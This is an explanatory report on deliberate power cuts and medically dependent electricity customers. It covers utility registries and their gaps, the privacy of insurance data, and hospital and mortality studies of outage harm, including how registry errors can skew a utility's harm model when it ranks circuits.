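# Power shutoffs and medically dependent customers: a test of automated triage

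## Planned power cuts and the people who cannot go without electricity

Electric utilities sometimes disconnect customers on purpose, either to prevent damaged lines from starting wildfires in dangerous fire weather or to keep the whole grid from collapsing when power stations cannot meet demand. Both practices are called load shedding. Most households lose food and a day's work during a cut, but it can be a medical emergency for someone who breathes with the help of a machine.

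A "medically dependent customer" is any household where someone needs electricity for equipment or treatment that protects health or life, whether or not the utility knows about the need. Utilities now use software to help decide whom to disconnect. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies most of northern and central California, runs a model that compares the expected harm of a fire with the expected harm of an outage. For such a model, someone has to choose a number to represent the harm an outage does to a person on a ventilator.

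### Three kinds of deliberate cut

| | Public safety power shutoff (PSPS) | Rolling blackout | Under-frequency load shedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Wind and dry vegetation around live lines | Supply falls short of demand | Grid frequency falls too far |
| Trigger | The utility's own decision | An order from the regional grid operator, which the utility carries out | Automatic relays |
| Notice | Usually a day or two, sometimes hours | Minutes to hours, often only a general warning | None |
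| Usual length | Many hours to several days | Minutes to a couple of hours per group | Until operators restore the balance |

A PSPS is a planned cut to power lines in dangerous fire weather. High wind can push branches and debris onto live lines and start a wind-driven fire, as PG&E (2026) explained to its regulator after a shutoff in May. Because the hazard comes with the weather, the utility can usually forecast it. Before the May shutoff, PG&E (2026) sent notices to about 7,400 customers on a Friday afternoon, cut the list to about 4,700 by Saturday evening as the forecast improved, and shut off the power on Sunday. PG&E warns customers that if the forecast gets worse, the first alert may come on the day of the shutoff.

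A PSPS continues after the wind dies down because crews first wait for a weather all-clear, then inspect the lines on foot, by vehicle and from the air, and repair any damage they find. In October 2020, PG&E cut power to about 345,000 customers, starting on a Sunday. KQED (2020) reported that PG&E had restored power to some 228,000 of them by Tuesday afternoon, which left about a third still without it.

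Rolling blackouts are short power cuts that utilities rotate among groups of customers. According to *Electric System Load Shedding*, a guide from the American Public Power Association, the trade body for community-owned utilities, a regional operator monitors supply and demand and orders a reduction, and the local utilities choose whom to disconnect. Austin's utility had planned to alternate 10 minutes off with 15 minutes on. The utility in Lincoln, Nebraska, had planned two-hour cuts but shortened them to one hour in February 2021 because of the cold. Rotation works only while there are enough circuits to rotate among, and in a deep shortage some stay off for much longer.

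Under-frequency load shedding is the grid's automatic emergency response to a sudden shortage of power. In North America, every large generator turns in step to produce current at 60 cycles per second. When demand suddenly exceeds generation, for instance because a large power station has failed, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops far enough, protective equipment takes more power stations offline, which makes the shortage worse. To prevent this, relays disconnect customers within a fraction of a second to seconds. Lincoln's relays drop 10% of the utility's total load at each of three frequency levels, so they can disconnect up to 30% of it before any operator has acted. Engineers decide months or years in advance which lines get the relays, and so which customers can be disconnected.

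### The scale of recent shutoffs

The shutoff that PG&E planned for 14 to 17 October 2026 gives an idea of how many customers such cuts now affect. On 13 October, PG&E (2026) was sending two-day-ahead notices to about 30,000 customers in 22 counties. A day later, *Planned PG&E Public Safety Power Shutoff Event Now Includes 88,000 Customers*, by company spokesman Moreno (2026), put the number at about 88,000 customers in 29 counties. Some 5,500 of them were medical baseline customers, households that get cheaper energy and extra outage notice under a California programme for people with medical needs. The latest revision alone had added about 25,000 customers and removed about 7,300, and PG&E published it on the morning of the day the cuts were due to begin. A newly listed customer who used an oxygen machine could have had less than a day to find a battery.

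PG&E then carried out nearly all of the planned shutoff. Stewart (2026), in *When will power be restored?*, reports that the company's outage map showed 85,511 customers without power at 10 a.m. on Friday 16 October, up from 61,730 the morning before. There is some reason for caution about this mid-event count, because the county figures Stewart gives for Friday exactly match Wednesday's forecast wherever the two can be compared. Either PG&E cut off exactly as many customers as it had planned to in those counties, or the map was repeating planned figures. The figure of 5,500 medical baseline customers is also a forecast. If the proportion held, about 5,300 of them were without power that Friday. The final numbers should be in the post-event report, which a California utility must file with its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), after a PSPS.

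CBS News' *PG&E eyes another Northern California power shutoff after weekend PSPS* (2026) reports that the shutoff was potentially the second within a week for about 3,000 customers. Repeat cuts matter for anyone who has just used up their spare batteries or oxygen cylinders.

A "customer" in all these figures is an account, usually a home or a business, which can cover several people. When PG&E's shutoffs peaked in late October 2019, nearly 1 million customers were without power at one time, or about 3 million people according to KQED. At the same ratio, the October 2026 plan covered roughly 260,000 people. PG&E's shutoffs varied widely between those years, and in 2022 the company cut off nobody for fire weather.

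The number of customers cut off each year has risen in the territory of Southern California Edison, which serves about 15 million people. LAist reported about 34,000 in 2023, about 137,000 in 2024 and nearly 526,000 in 2025 up to 1 August. Edison counts 8 shutoff events in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, and the CPUC's *PSPS Post-Event Reports* page lists the same number of Edison filings for 2023 and 2024. There were fewer events in 2025 than in 2024, but they were much larger, averaging at least 37,000 customers each, compared with about 7,000. Edison had by then revisited its maps of high-fire-risk areas. *Edison blackouts increase sharply* (Petersen, 2025) reported that in the autumn the company told communities in fire-prone areas to expect more shutoffs, and possibly longer ones. These yearly totals measure disconnections better than people affected, because a household that loses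 power in three events may be counted three times.

### Why a utility switches circuits and not homes

A circuit, also called a feeder, is a line that leaves a substation through a breaker and branches along streets and country roads, typically serving several hundred to a few thousand customers. Opening the breaker disconnects them all. Switches further out let the utility cut only part of a circuit, though even that part covers a neighbourhood. In one shutoff, PG&E spared about 1,000 customers by finding ways to turn off smaller areas.

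In a PSPS, the utility has to shut off whole sections of line because the live wire is the fire hazard. Disconnecting a thousand homes at their meters would leave the wire just as likely to start a fire. To keep one ventilator running from the grid, the utility would have to keep every stretch of line between the substation and that house energised in high wind. Neighbours along the way would also keep their power, but they would still face the fire risk.

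A rolling blackout is different, because its only aim is to reduce demand. Many modern meters contain a switch that the utility can open remotely, so in principle it could disconnect a street and leave one house on. Utilities generally still cut power by feeder, as Lincoln did in 2021, because opening one breaker removes a known block of demand at once, while thousands of separate commands to meters take longer and some fail. This limit comes from equipment and habit, and could change. Under-frequency relays usually open the breaker too, so they cut power to the whole feeder.

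Utilities exempt some circuits from rolling blackouts. Lincoln's list of critical loads includes hospitals, nursing homes, dialysis centres and water pumping stations. Its general categories do not include private homes, even though a home may contain the same dialysis machine as a centre. A patient whose house shares a feeder with a hospital may keep power through the whole emergency while another patient a street away loses it.

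A utility that spared every circuit with a medically dependent customer on it would shut off hardly any power. In the October 2026 figures, one customer in sixteen was on medical baseline, so a circuit of 1,500 customers would have more than ninety such households on average. The share varies from place to place. In PG&E's county figures, medical baseline customers made up nearly 10% of those due to lose power in Shasta County and about 1.4% in Alpine County. Utilities therefore have to choose between larger and smaller groups of people at risk, and some of those people are in much more danger than others.

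### What the equipment does and how long a person can manage without it

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe well enough alone, for example because of a spinal injury or muscle disease. If the person cannot breathe at all without it, a failure can cause brain damage and death within minutes. Home ventilators for such patients normally have a battery that lasts a matter of hours, and spare batteries extend that. Other people use a ventilator only at night and can get through an evening without one, though perhaps not several nights.

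Oxygen concentrators are much more common. They filter nitrogen out of room air and deliver what remains, mostly oxygen, through a tube to the nose. The large ones that people use at home generally have no battery, so they stop when the power goes out. Some users then become breathless within minutes, while others can sit quietly for hours with low oxygen and come to little harm. The usual backup is an oxygen cylinder. A common portable size holds about 680 litres, which lasts 5 hours and 40 minutes at a flow of 2 litres a minute, or about 2 hours and 15 minutes at 5 litres a minute. Either is more than enough for a one-hour rolling blackout, but a two-day PSPS would take nine cylinders at the lower flow.

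Dialysis removes waste, excess fluid and potassium from the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. A delay of some hours is rarely serious, but after two or three days without treatment, potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm and fluid can collect in the lungs. Home haemodialysis, which passes the blood through a machine, also needs water, and a rural house with an electric well pump loses its water supply when the power is cut. Patients on peritoneal dialysis, which uses fluid in the abdomen, can often change the fluid by hand instead of by machine if they have learned how.

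Losing power to a bed or wheelchair is more urgent than it may look. Someone who cannot turn over may rely on an air mattress that shifts pressure around the body. Without power, the mattress may go flat, and the person's skin can begin to break down within hours. Once a powered wheelchair's battery runs out, its owner may be unable to leave the house, and a PSPS happens in the same weather in which people may have to flee a fire.

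Refrigerated medicine usually allows the most time. A closed refrigerator stays cold for about four hours. Most insulin then keeps for around four weeks at room temperature, but not in a very hot house. Some other drugs spoil sooner.

The same person can be safe in one kind of power cut and at risk of dying in another. Someone who depends fully on a ventilator with a four-hour battery will get through a one-hour turn in a rolling blackout. The battery would run out during a two-day public safety power shutoff, but the utility would probably give a day's warning, enough time for a relative to drive the patient somewhere with power. Under-frequency load shedding gives no warning, so the patient's safety depends on whether the battery is already charged. A count of medically dependent customers on a circuit doesn't capture these differences. Medical baseline enrolment doesn't measure how many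 people are in immediate danger either, since it includes people with less urgent needs and leaves out everyone who never applied.

### Triage without an examination

Triage means sorting patients by urgency and likely benefit when there is not enough care for everyone at once. Army surgeons developed it on battlefields, and emergency department nurses do a milder form of it every day. Deciding who loses power is similar because time is short, needs are unequal, and a rule that does the most good overall can leave a particular person to die.

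A rolling blackout is the closest parallel to patients competing for a hospital bed, because there is too little electricity and someone must go without. A public safety power shutoff (PSPS) is a weaker parallel. The utility has plenty of electricity but withholds it to prevent a fire, and the people it disconnects are often among those the fire would reach first. The shutoff may therefore both endanger and protect the same medically dependent customer.

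The utility's position is harder than the nurse's in two other ways. First, nobody examines the patient before the utility decides. A nurse can look at someone's breathing, change her mind ten minutes later and move the person up the queue. A utility works from an enrolment record that may be years old, and it usually cannot tell whether the person is at home or whether the spare battery works. Second, a nurse can give the next bed to a single patient, but a utility has to keep the whole circuit on to keep one patient's power on.

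A shutoff also differs morally from triage because it stops a machine that was working, whereas a patient whom the nurse sends back to the waiting room is no worse off than on arrival. A closer medical comparison may be taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another, which many people find harder to justify than never having provided it. But a utility can cut the circuit and still help the person, an option a crowded ward often lacks. For the October 2026 shutoff, PG&E planned more than 40 centres with power and supplies. These are useful to someone with a portable oxygen concentrator and a car, but they do very little for someone who cannot leave a bed.

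How should a utility weigh the total harm of cutting power, or of leaving it on, against the danger to a few people it could identify by name? How much of that weighing can it leave to software before a person has to decide?

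## Finding out who depends on electricity to stay alive

An electricity meter measures how much power a house uses, but not what is plugged in. A home oxygen concentrator uses less power than a toaster. So a utility generally learns that a customer is medically dependent on electricity only when somebody tells it, usually on a form. Any software that assesses the danger of an outage starts from those forms.

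### How a household gets onto a list

Some registries take the household's word for the need, while others want a signature from a doctor.

| Registry | Who vouches for the need | How long it lasts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical baseline (California) | A doctor, physician assistant or nurse practitioner | Renewable; usually a new signature every two years unless the condition is permanent | Cheaper energy, extra shutoff notices |
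| Self-identified vulnerable (PG&E) | The household | 365 days, renewable | A visit if earlier alerts go unanswered |
| Critical care (Edison) | A physician | Depends on medical baseline enrolment | A flag for the most urgent cases |
| Critical care (Texas) | A physician | Two years | Extra notice before disconnection for unpaid bills |
| Chronic condition (Texas) | A physician | 90 days, or up to a year for a lifelong condition | Extra notice before disconnection for unpaid bills |
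| Priority Services Register (Britain) | The household | Network companies recheck about every two years | Notice of planned cuts, help during outages |
| Life support register (Australia, 2020 rules) | A medical practitioner | Until the need ends or the household moves | Four business days' written notice of planned cuts |
| emPOWER (US) | Nobody; an insurance claim stands in | Updated monthly | Totals for emergency planners |

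California's medical baseline program is mainly a discount for people whose illness raises their bills, and its eligibility rules reflect that. Under PG&E's *2026 Access and Functional Needs (AFN) Plan for Public Safety Power Shutoff* (2026), a practitioner must certify that a full-time resident has a qualifying condition. Residents can qualify if they depend on life-support equipment, or if they need extra heating or cooling because of paralysis, multiple sclerosis or scleroderma, a disease that hardens the skin. In Southern California Edison's territory, an enrolled household gets another 16.5 kilowatt-hours a day at the lowest rate, according to the utility's *Public Safety Partner Guide to PSPS Customer Resources* (2026). Devices used for therapy don't qualify unless they are medically required to sustain life, according to Edison's customer newsletter, *Customer Connection* (2026).

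A household can declare itself vulnerable without a practitioner's signature. PG&E asks whether someone at home has a serious illness that could become life-threatening if the power went off, and accepts the answer without checking it. Regulators created this category to protect people who had fallen behind on their bills. In mid-2025 the status still lapsed after 90 days unless the household applied for a longer term, according to PG&E's *2025 Access and Functional Needs (AFN) Plan for Public Safety Power Shutoff* (2025). It now lasts a year. PG&E also keeps a separate flag for homes with medical equipment, which never expires and so can remain in place after the patient has died.

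Edison offers a similar self-certification, valid for up to a year, which brings the same extra contact attempts as medical baseline. This is described in the 2026 plan Edison prepared with PG&E and San Diego Gas & Electric, and the three call themselves the Joint IOUs (investor-owned utilities). Edison's critical care group is much narrower. A physician must verify that the customer needs life-support equipment and cannot go without power for more than two hours, according to Southern California Edison's *Free Battery Solution Keeps Critical Care Customers Safe During Outages*. A triage nurse would first want to know how long a person can manage without power, but none of the other entry tests in the table covers this.

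Texas sorts people into two groups when they apply. Critical care customers have been diagnosed by a physician as dependent on an electric device to stay alive. Chronic condition customers need a device, or electric heating or cooling, to prevent a serious decline in health. Sorting people at the start is useful, but the short terms are hard on the chronic group, because a patient with a long but not lifelong illness may have to reapply every three months. Neither designation guarantees power in an emergency.

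Britain's register is far broader. People can sign up by phone or online without providing proof, and pensioners and families with children under five qualify alongside ventilator users. Network companies record a code for each kind of need, so they can identify homes with breathing equipment if the person who took the call entered the right code.

Australia's rules cover oxygen concentrators, dialysis machines, life-support ventilators, a few other named devices, and anything else that a registered medical practitioner certifies as life support (Bean, Snow and colleagues, 2020, *Keeping the power on to home medical devices*). A company that failed to give written notice of a planned cut could face a fine of 20,000 Australian dollars. This protection is stronger than most registries give, but it doesn't cover storms or sudden failures.

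### How many people the lists miss

PG&E had 250,715 customers on medical baseline at the end of June 2026, according to the July 2026 update to its plan. Southern California Edison's *Quarterly Update to Its 2026 Access and Functional Needs Plan* (2026) reports 130,368 households, representing 136,392 patients. California has no official estimate of how many people qualify, so it is unclear what share of eligible people are enrolled. In September 2021 the CPUC authorised the utilities to propose a study of the eligible population. They filed a design and budget in September 2024 and were still waiting for approval in July 2026.

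The figures the utilities do publish suggest large gaps. Percentages in the Joint IOUs' plan imply that about 4.5% of PG&E's residential customers and 4.8% of San Diego's were on medical baseline in December 2025, but only about 2.4% of Edison's. These shares are rough because the plan mixes counts of people with counts of accounts. All three utilities run the programme under the same state regulator. Differences in how well each utility finds and enrols people seem a likelier explanation than differences in health. People around Los Angeles may be somewhat healthier than people around San Diego, but it is hard to believe that they are half as likely to need the programme.

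The most direct measurement of coverage comes from a telephone survey of 887 New York City adults in November and December 2016, reported in *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* (Dominianni, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018). Of the 77 respondents who lived with someone who depended on an electric medical device, only 40% said that person was registered with a utility to get early notice of an outage.

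This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 25 respondents who said yes and 45 who said no. Chance alone could put the true share anywhere from about 28% to 52%, before allowing for the way the researchers weighted the sample. The response rate was 12%, and some respondents may not have known whether a relative had registered. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as dependence. About 9% reported a dependent person at home, twice the share of PG&E's customers on medical baseline, so the group probably included many people who could manage for a day without power.

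Registration may pick up the more serious cases. In the same data, 90% of respondents with a registered household member worried that an outage could cause injury or illness, compared with 68% of those whose household member was unregistered. If worry reflects actual danger, a list that includes 40% of device users might include more than 40% of those who would die without power. The groups are small, though, so this evidence is only suggestive.

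The survey is now ten years old. PG&E's own records are newer but less direct. By June 2026, 30,774 customers in its high-fire-risk areas had told PG&E that someone at home used durable medical equipment (devices built for repeated use, such as concentrators) but were not on medical baseline. About 64,000 people in those areas were on the programme in December 2025. Even if all of them used such equipment, the programme would cover only about two-thirds of the users PG&E knows about. The real share could well be lower, since some people enrolled because they need heating or cooling, and other equipment users have not told PG&E about their devices. However, some of the 30,774 presumably own devices they could do without for a while.

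National estimates vary even more. Bean and colleagues cite a US study that found over 685,000 electricity-dependent people living at home. The *Program Executive Summary* from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) puts the number of at-risk people on Medicare alone at over 4 million. (Medicare is the federal insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities.) This sixfold gap comes more from different definitions than from counting errors. Anyone who quotes a coverage rate should say which equipment and people the denominator includes.

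### Who is missing and who ranks too high

Utilities can easily miss tenants who share a meter. In many mobile home parks and older apartment buildings, the owner holds the only account and the utility has no relationship with the residents. PG&E lets these tenants apply for medical baseline, but only 2,696 had enrolled by June 2026, about 1% of the list. To reach the rest, the company relies on owners and property managers to pass on the leaflets it sends them. In spring 2026 it also began a survey of people who may qualify for help but don't hold an account.

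New patients are missing from the medical baseline list for a while, even if they do everything right. PG&E added 21,641 people in the first half of 2026, about 3,600 a month. If each of them took two months to appear on the list after first needing the programme, about 7,200 people were waiting at any one time. A patient who goes home from hospital with an oxygen concentrator on a Friday in October could still be unlisted during a shutoff that weekend. Bean and colleagues point out that people who borrow equipment for two or three days may never bother to register.

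People without a regular doctor may not have anyone to sign the form. Self-certification helps them if they hear about it. PG&E's full-time residence rule for medical baseline also excludes someone staying with a daughter for a month to recover from surgery.

People can also drop off a list. PG&E removed 24,718 customers from medical baseline in May and June 2025, and enrolment fell by about 8% in those two months. In a typical month of 2026 it removed fewer than 2,000. The enrolment total doesn't show why people were removed. The list became more accurate if they had died, moved away or recovered, but if they had missed a renewal letter, some of them were still on ventilators.

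The opposite error is to rank someone too high. Medical baseline gives a person who needs a cooler bedroom the same listing as a person who cannot breathe unaided. Heat can kill someone with multiple sclerosis, but not on a mild, windy autumn night. The problem is greater in Britain, where pensioners in good health are also listed.

A correct register entry may not protect a patient if the utility's records show the house connected to the wrong wire. Australian streets usually carry three live conductors, called phases, and each house typically takes its supply from one of them. According to Bean and colleagues, the records of which house is on which phase can be decades old, and crews sometimes move houses between phases during storm repairs without updating the records. A utility that switches off one phase for maintenance can therefore cut off a registered patient whose house is recorded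 as being on another.

The researchers tested a way for software to correct phase records. Voltage rises and falls together in houses on the same phase, so they compared minute-by-minute voltage readings from 68 houses on two transformers and had an algorithm sort the houses into three groups per transformer. The groups agreed with the network operator's audit for 64 houses, and the researchers suspect that two of the four mismatches were errors in the records. The test was small, and recording a house on the wrong phase matters less in a wildfire shutoff, which normally disconnects all three phases at once. Assigning a house to the wrong circuit would matter in any kind of power cut.

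### What both errors do to a shutoff model

Suppose a territory has 1,000 households in which someone depends on a device to stay alive. The registry lists 400 of them, along with 600 other households with lesser needs.

The list includes 400 of the 1,000 people whose lives depend on electricity, or 40%. Those 400 people also make up 40% of the list, but only because the list happens to contain 1,000 people too. If the utility removed all 600 less critical cases, everyone left on the list would be life-critical, but the list would still include only 40% of the people in danger.

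Suppose a model assumes the list is accurate and counts an outage as 10 units of harm at any listed home and 1 at any other. (The 10 is illustrative, and some of the lesser cases would deserve more than 1.) The 600 missing households each count as 1 instead of 10, so the model understates the harm of an outage by 5,400 units. On its own, this error makes the utility too ready to cut power. The model also overstates the harm by 5,400 units because it counts each of the 600 lesser cases as 10 instead of 1. This second error leaves lines live that should be off, which endangers everyone nearby in fire weather.

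Across the whole territory, the two errors cancel. The model gives the correct total for these 1,600 households, 10,600 units, so checking that total wouldn't reveal the errors. But a utility chooses between circuits, and the errors aren't spread evenly across them. Circuit A could serve a suburb where people have their own accounts and regular doctors, while Circuit B could serve mobile home parks with shared meters.

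| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, life-critical | 20 | 30 |
| Listed, lesser need | 80 | 0 |
| Life-critical but not listed | 0 | 70 |
| Harm according to the model | 1,000 | 370 |
| Harm with perfect information | 280 | 1,000 |

If the utility can keep only one of these circuits on, the model ranks A first, although B has five times as many people whose lives depend on power. Giving registered customers more weight makes the error larger. With a weight of 100, the model rates an outage on A as more than three times as harmful as one on B, when an outage on B would actually be nearly five times as harmful. Scaling up the list to allow for the 60% who are missing doesn't work either. Multiplying every count by 2.5 would raise B's 30 to 75, which is closer to the true number, but it would also raise A's 100 to 250.

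To correct the ranking, the utility needs to know where the uncounted people live. PG&E already uses a statistical model to estimate which customers may qualify for medical baseline, and it sends letters to those who often lose power in shutoffs. A wrong estimate there only results in an unnecessary letter, so the estimates would need much closer checking before anyone used them to decide which circuit stays on.

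### Insurance claims and the cost to privacy

Insurers can often identify people who use electric medical equipment when the utility can't. When a supplier provides an oxygen concentrator to a Medicare patient, it bills Medicare, and the claim identifies both the patient and the equipment. HHS set up its emPOWER programme in 2013 to use such claims for planning. The programme counts people with claims for fourteen types of equipment, according to HHS, and publishes monthly totals down to the ZIP code. Patients are counted without having to apply or get a doctor to sign a form for the utility.

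The method seems accurate for the most urgent equipment. In a June 2013 drill in New Orleans, officials compared Medicare records with what they found in people's homes, and the records were 93% accurate for concentrators and ventilators. The method misses children and most working-age adults, because other insurers pay for their care. The total also mixes very different needs, since the equipment HHS counts ranges from mechanical heart pumps to electric beds. A claim shows that a patient received a device, but gives little indication of whether they still use it or how long they can go without it.

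A utility could use the ZIP code totals to find gaps in its registry. If the claims show 200 device users in an area and the registry lists only 40, the utility could send people there to knock on doors. The totals are less useful for choosing which lines to shut off, because ZIP codes and circuits have different boundaries. HHS also reports any count from 1 to 10 as 11 to protect patients' identities. Ten rural ZIP codes with two device users each would therefore appear to have 110 users instead of 20, and fire shutoffs fall heavily on such thinly populated areas.

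More detailed data exist, but HHS restricts them. HHS's *Emergency Planning Dataset* gives public health authorities and their approved partners totals by equipment and health service. HHS can also give names and addresses to a health authority for outreach in an emergency, but an electricity company doesn't qualify as one. In California, individual records go from the utility to the government. When a county emergency office asks during a shutoff, Edison shares information about the medical baseline customers who may lose power.

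Using Medicare claims to identify these customers calls for caution. People whose suppliers billed Medicare for an oxygen concentrator have not chosen to tell their utility about an illness, as applicants for medical baseline have. Burglars and fraudsters could exploit a leaked list of bedridden people and the hours when their streets will be dark. Fear of such a leak could also discourage people from registering, which would make it even harder to find those who depend on electricity.

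Instead of handing over names, the health agency could do the matching itself. The utility would send it the addresses on each section of line that can be switched off separately, and the agency would send back a count for each section. The counts would give a shutoff model most of the data it needs without putting any diagnoses in the utility's files. But on a short rural section with six houses, a count of one comes close to identifying the patient. The agency could withhold counts that small, but then the model would miss that patient. For those few homes, having a county nurse visit and ask permission to share the address would probably work better than any rule about data.

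## Estimating the harm an outage does

Even a utility with a perfect list of medically dependent customers would have to estimate how many of them an outage of a given length would injure or kill. Researchers estimate this mainly from hospital and death records, which cover whole populations but rarely show who was using medical equipment at home when the power failed.

### Hospital admissions among older Americans

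In *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, McBrien, Mork and colleagues (2026) matched outages in 2,161 US counties in 2018 with emergency hospital admissions among about 23.6 million Medicare patients aged 65 and over. They counted a county as exposed on any day when at least 1% of its customers had no power for eight or more hours in a row.

The study used a case-crossover design, which compares a place with itself at other times. If a county had an outage on a Tuesday in March, the researchers compared that day's admissions with those on the other Tuesdays that month. A county's poverty and hospital quality hardly change within a month, so neither can explain a difference between two Tuesdays. Weather does change, so the researchers adjusted for temperature, rain and wind.

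Emergency admissions for heart and circulatory disease were 2.0% higher on the day after an outage (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 2.6%). Admissions for lung disease were 2.5% higher on the day of the outage (1.2% to 3.8%). When at least 5% of customers lost power, the increases were 3.1% for heart and circulatory disease and 6.7% for lung disease. The researchers estimate that outages cause about 2,400 heart admissions and 1,800 lung admissions a year in this group.

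These percentages are for whole counties, where most people may have had power all day. If exactly 1% of older residents had lost power, their lung admissions would have had to reach three and a half times the normal rate to raise the county's rate by 2.5%. Many outages were larger than that, so the true multiple is probably lower. Some of the increase may also come from the storms that caused the outages, because a storm can put people in hospital in ways that adjusting for wind speed doesn't capture.

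McBrien and colleagues found no safe outage duration. Admissions rose by about 0.1% for each additional hour without power, and a straight line fitted the data better than a curve. They conclude that even one-hour outages lead to more admissions, but the evidence for this is weaker than for their main result. A straight line assigns some harm to the first hour whether or not that hour does any, and they did not separately examine any group of outages shorter than four hours. Their data also count the customers without power in each county each hour but do not follow individual homes, so a rolling blackout that cut off eight neighbourhoods for an hour each could look the same as one eight-hour outage.

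The researchers expected outages to do more harm in counties where more people used electric medical equipment. Equipment use made no difference to heart admissions, and for lung admissions the result was the opposite. Lung admissions rose only on the day of the outage in the counties with the most equipment, but stayed high for two more days in those with the least.

The most worrying explanation is that some equipment users die before they reach a hospital, so they never appear as admissions. McBrien and colleagues raise this possibility but had no individual equipment records to test it. Equipment users may also be better prepared for outages. The New York City Health Department's *How power outages affect health* describes a survey in which 70% of people with an equipment user at home had basic emergency supplies, compared with 56% of others. But those supplies were a flashlight and three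 days of food and water, not backup power for medical equipment. The equipment counts also include beds and wheelchairs, and some users may live in nursing homes that have generators.

Differences between the counties may matter more than any of this. The quarter of counties with the least equipment use contained 14.2 million of the patients, ten times as many as the quarter with the most use, so the comparison is largely between populous counties and small ones. Other studies have found that outages have stronger effects in cities. Equipment use also differed little, from under 0.5% of Medicare patients in the lowest quarter to over 0.8% in the highest. The result is therefore poor evidence that equipment users are safer than other people.

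### Hospital visits during fire shutoffs

That national study couldn't separate planned outages from accidental ones. *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization* (Wilner, Jones-Ngo and colleagues, 2026) looked only at California's PSPS events from 2013 to 2019. It used the same kind of design, but with ZIP codes instead of counties, and counted adults' emergency department visits as well as unplanned admissions.

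When a shutoff cut power to more than 593 customers in a ZIP code and there was no wildfire smoke, the odds of a hospital visit for lung disease were 6% higher that day (2% to 11%). For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways, they were 29% higher (15% to 44%). More than a tenth of people with COPD rely on long-term oxygen therapy, so one would expect roughly this pattern if failed oxygen equipment were part of the cause. When there was moderate smoke on the same day, the odds of a COPD visit were 37% higher.

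Heart visits didn't increase, unlike in the national study. Weather may partly explain the difference, since McBrien and colleagues found that outages affected heart admissions more on unusually hot days. California's customers also usually had some warning, and the study included adults as young as 20. Smaller shutoffs had no clear effect, perhaps because most people in those ZIP codes still had power.

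The researchers didn't know whether a patient was at home during the shutoff or staying with relatives, and they couldn't count anyone who died without reaching a hospital. Even so, this is the most relevant of the health studies for a utility planning a fire shutoff, and its COPD result is the clearest sign that shutoffs harm people with lung disease.

### Deaths, and how much the weather explains

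About half of Florida's nursing homes lost power when Hurricane Irma hit in September 2017. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) compared 27,892 residents of homes that lost power with 26,203 residents of homes that reported no loss. In the homes that lost power, the odds of dying were 25% higher within 7 days (confidence interval 5% to 48%) and 12% higher within 30 days (2% to 23%). Hospital admissions barely differed overall, so a study that counted only admissions would have missed most of this harm.

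Both groups went through the hurricane, so the storm itself is a less likely explanation than it would be in a comparison with an ordinary week. But the homes that lost power may also have been in the places with the worst damage. Their residents were slightly older too, and the main analysis adjusted for the type of home but not for age. Age probably isn't the whole explanation, since the estimates within each age group were similar, at 18% to 25% higher odds of death within a week. The researchers didn't know how long most homes were without power.

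Heat complicates these comparisons because it can be both a rival explanation and part of the harm. A study should exclude deaths that heat would have caused even with the power on, but count those that occur because air conditioning fails. Adjusting for outdoor temperature does this. After Irma, 12 residents of one nursing home near Miami died when the building lost its cooling, and a medical examiner ruled heat the main cause of many of the deaths. But the 25% figure should not be applied to a cool, windy night in northern California, when nobody needs air conditioning.

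The evidence from cold weather is mixed. Dominianni, Lane and colleagues (2017), in *Health Impacts of Citywide and Localized Power Outages in New York City*, studied local outages in 66 parts of the city's grid and found 6% more deaths after cold-weather outages (1% to 12%), after adjusting for temperature. In Texas, Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, followed 45,439 long-stay residents through the storm of February 2021. Homes that lost both power and water had clearly higher death rates afterwards, while homes that lost only power did not. However, the researchers left out the week of the storm and the week after, so the comparison would miss anyone who died in the first days because a machine stopped.

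New York's blackout of August 2003 began on a hot afternoon, and some areas had no power until the following evening. Anderson and Bell, in *Lights Out*, estimated that it caused about 90 deaths. Accidental deaths more than doubled, and other deaths rose by 25% (12% to 41%) after an adjustment for weather. Mortality stayed slightly high for the rest of the month, so the blackout had not simply killed people who would have died within a few days anyway. Equipment failure was clearly a problem. Bean and colleagues cite research on the blackout in which people with home medical devices made up 22% of hospital admissions over 24 hours. But the death figures don't show how many of the 90 people used such devices.

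The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a cleaner test because it lasted about ten hours in mild weather with no storm. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compares deaths with the number expected without the blackout. It estimates 167 additional deaths in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and finds no clear increase in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses Spain's official monitoring system and estimates 147 additional deaths, but with a range from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more.

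The two Spanish estimates agree closely, but they are based on the same deaths, so they don't independently confirm each other. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in deaths over the full week. Some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, or the effect may have been too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Power outages probably do kill people even in mild weather, but these studies can't support a model that gives a precise number of deaths per outage.

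### Deaths of named people

Robert Mardis died during PG&E's shutoff of October 2019. His daughter told the Los Angeles Times that the power went off at about 3:30 a.m. and stopped the machine that kept his airway open while he slept (*Man, 67, died 12 minutes after PG&E cut power*, 2019). He got up to reach his portable oxygen and collapsed before the family could start a generator.

The coroner carried out an autopsy two days later. *Coroner Investigation* (El Dorado County Sheriff's Office, 2019) attributes Mardis's death to severe coronary artery atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. It also says that he had a history of COPD and that the shutoff did not cause his death.

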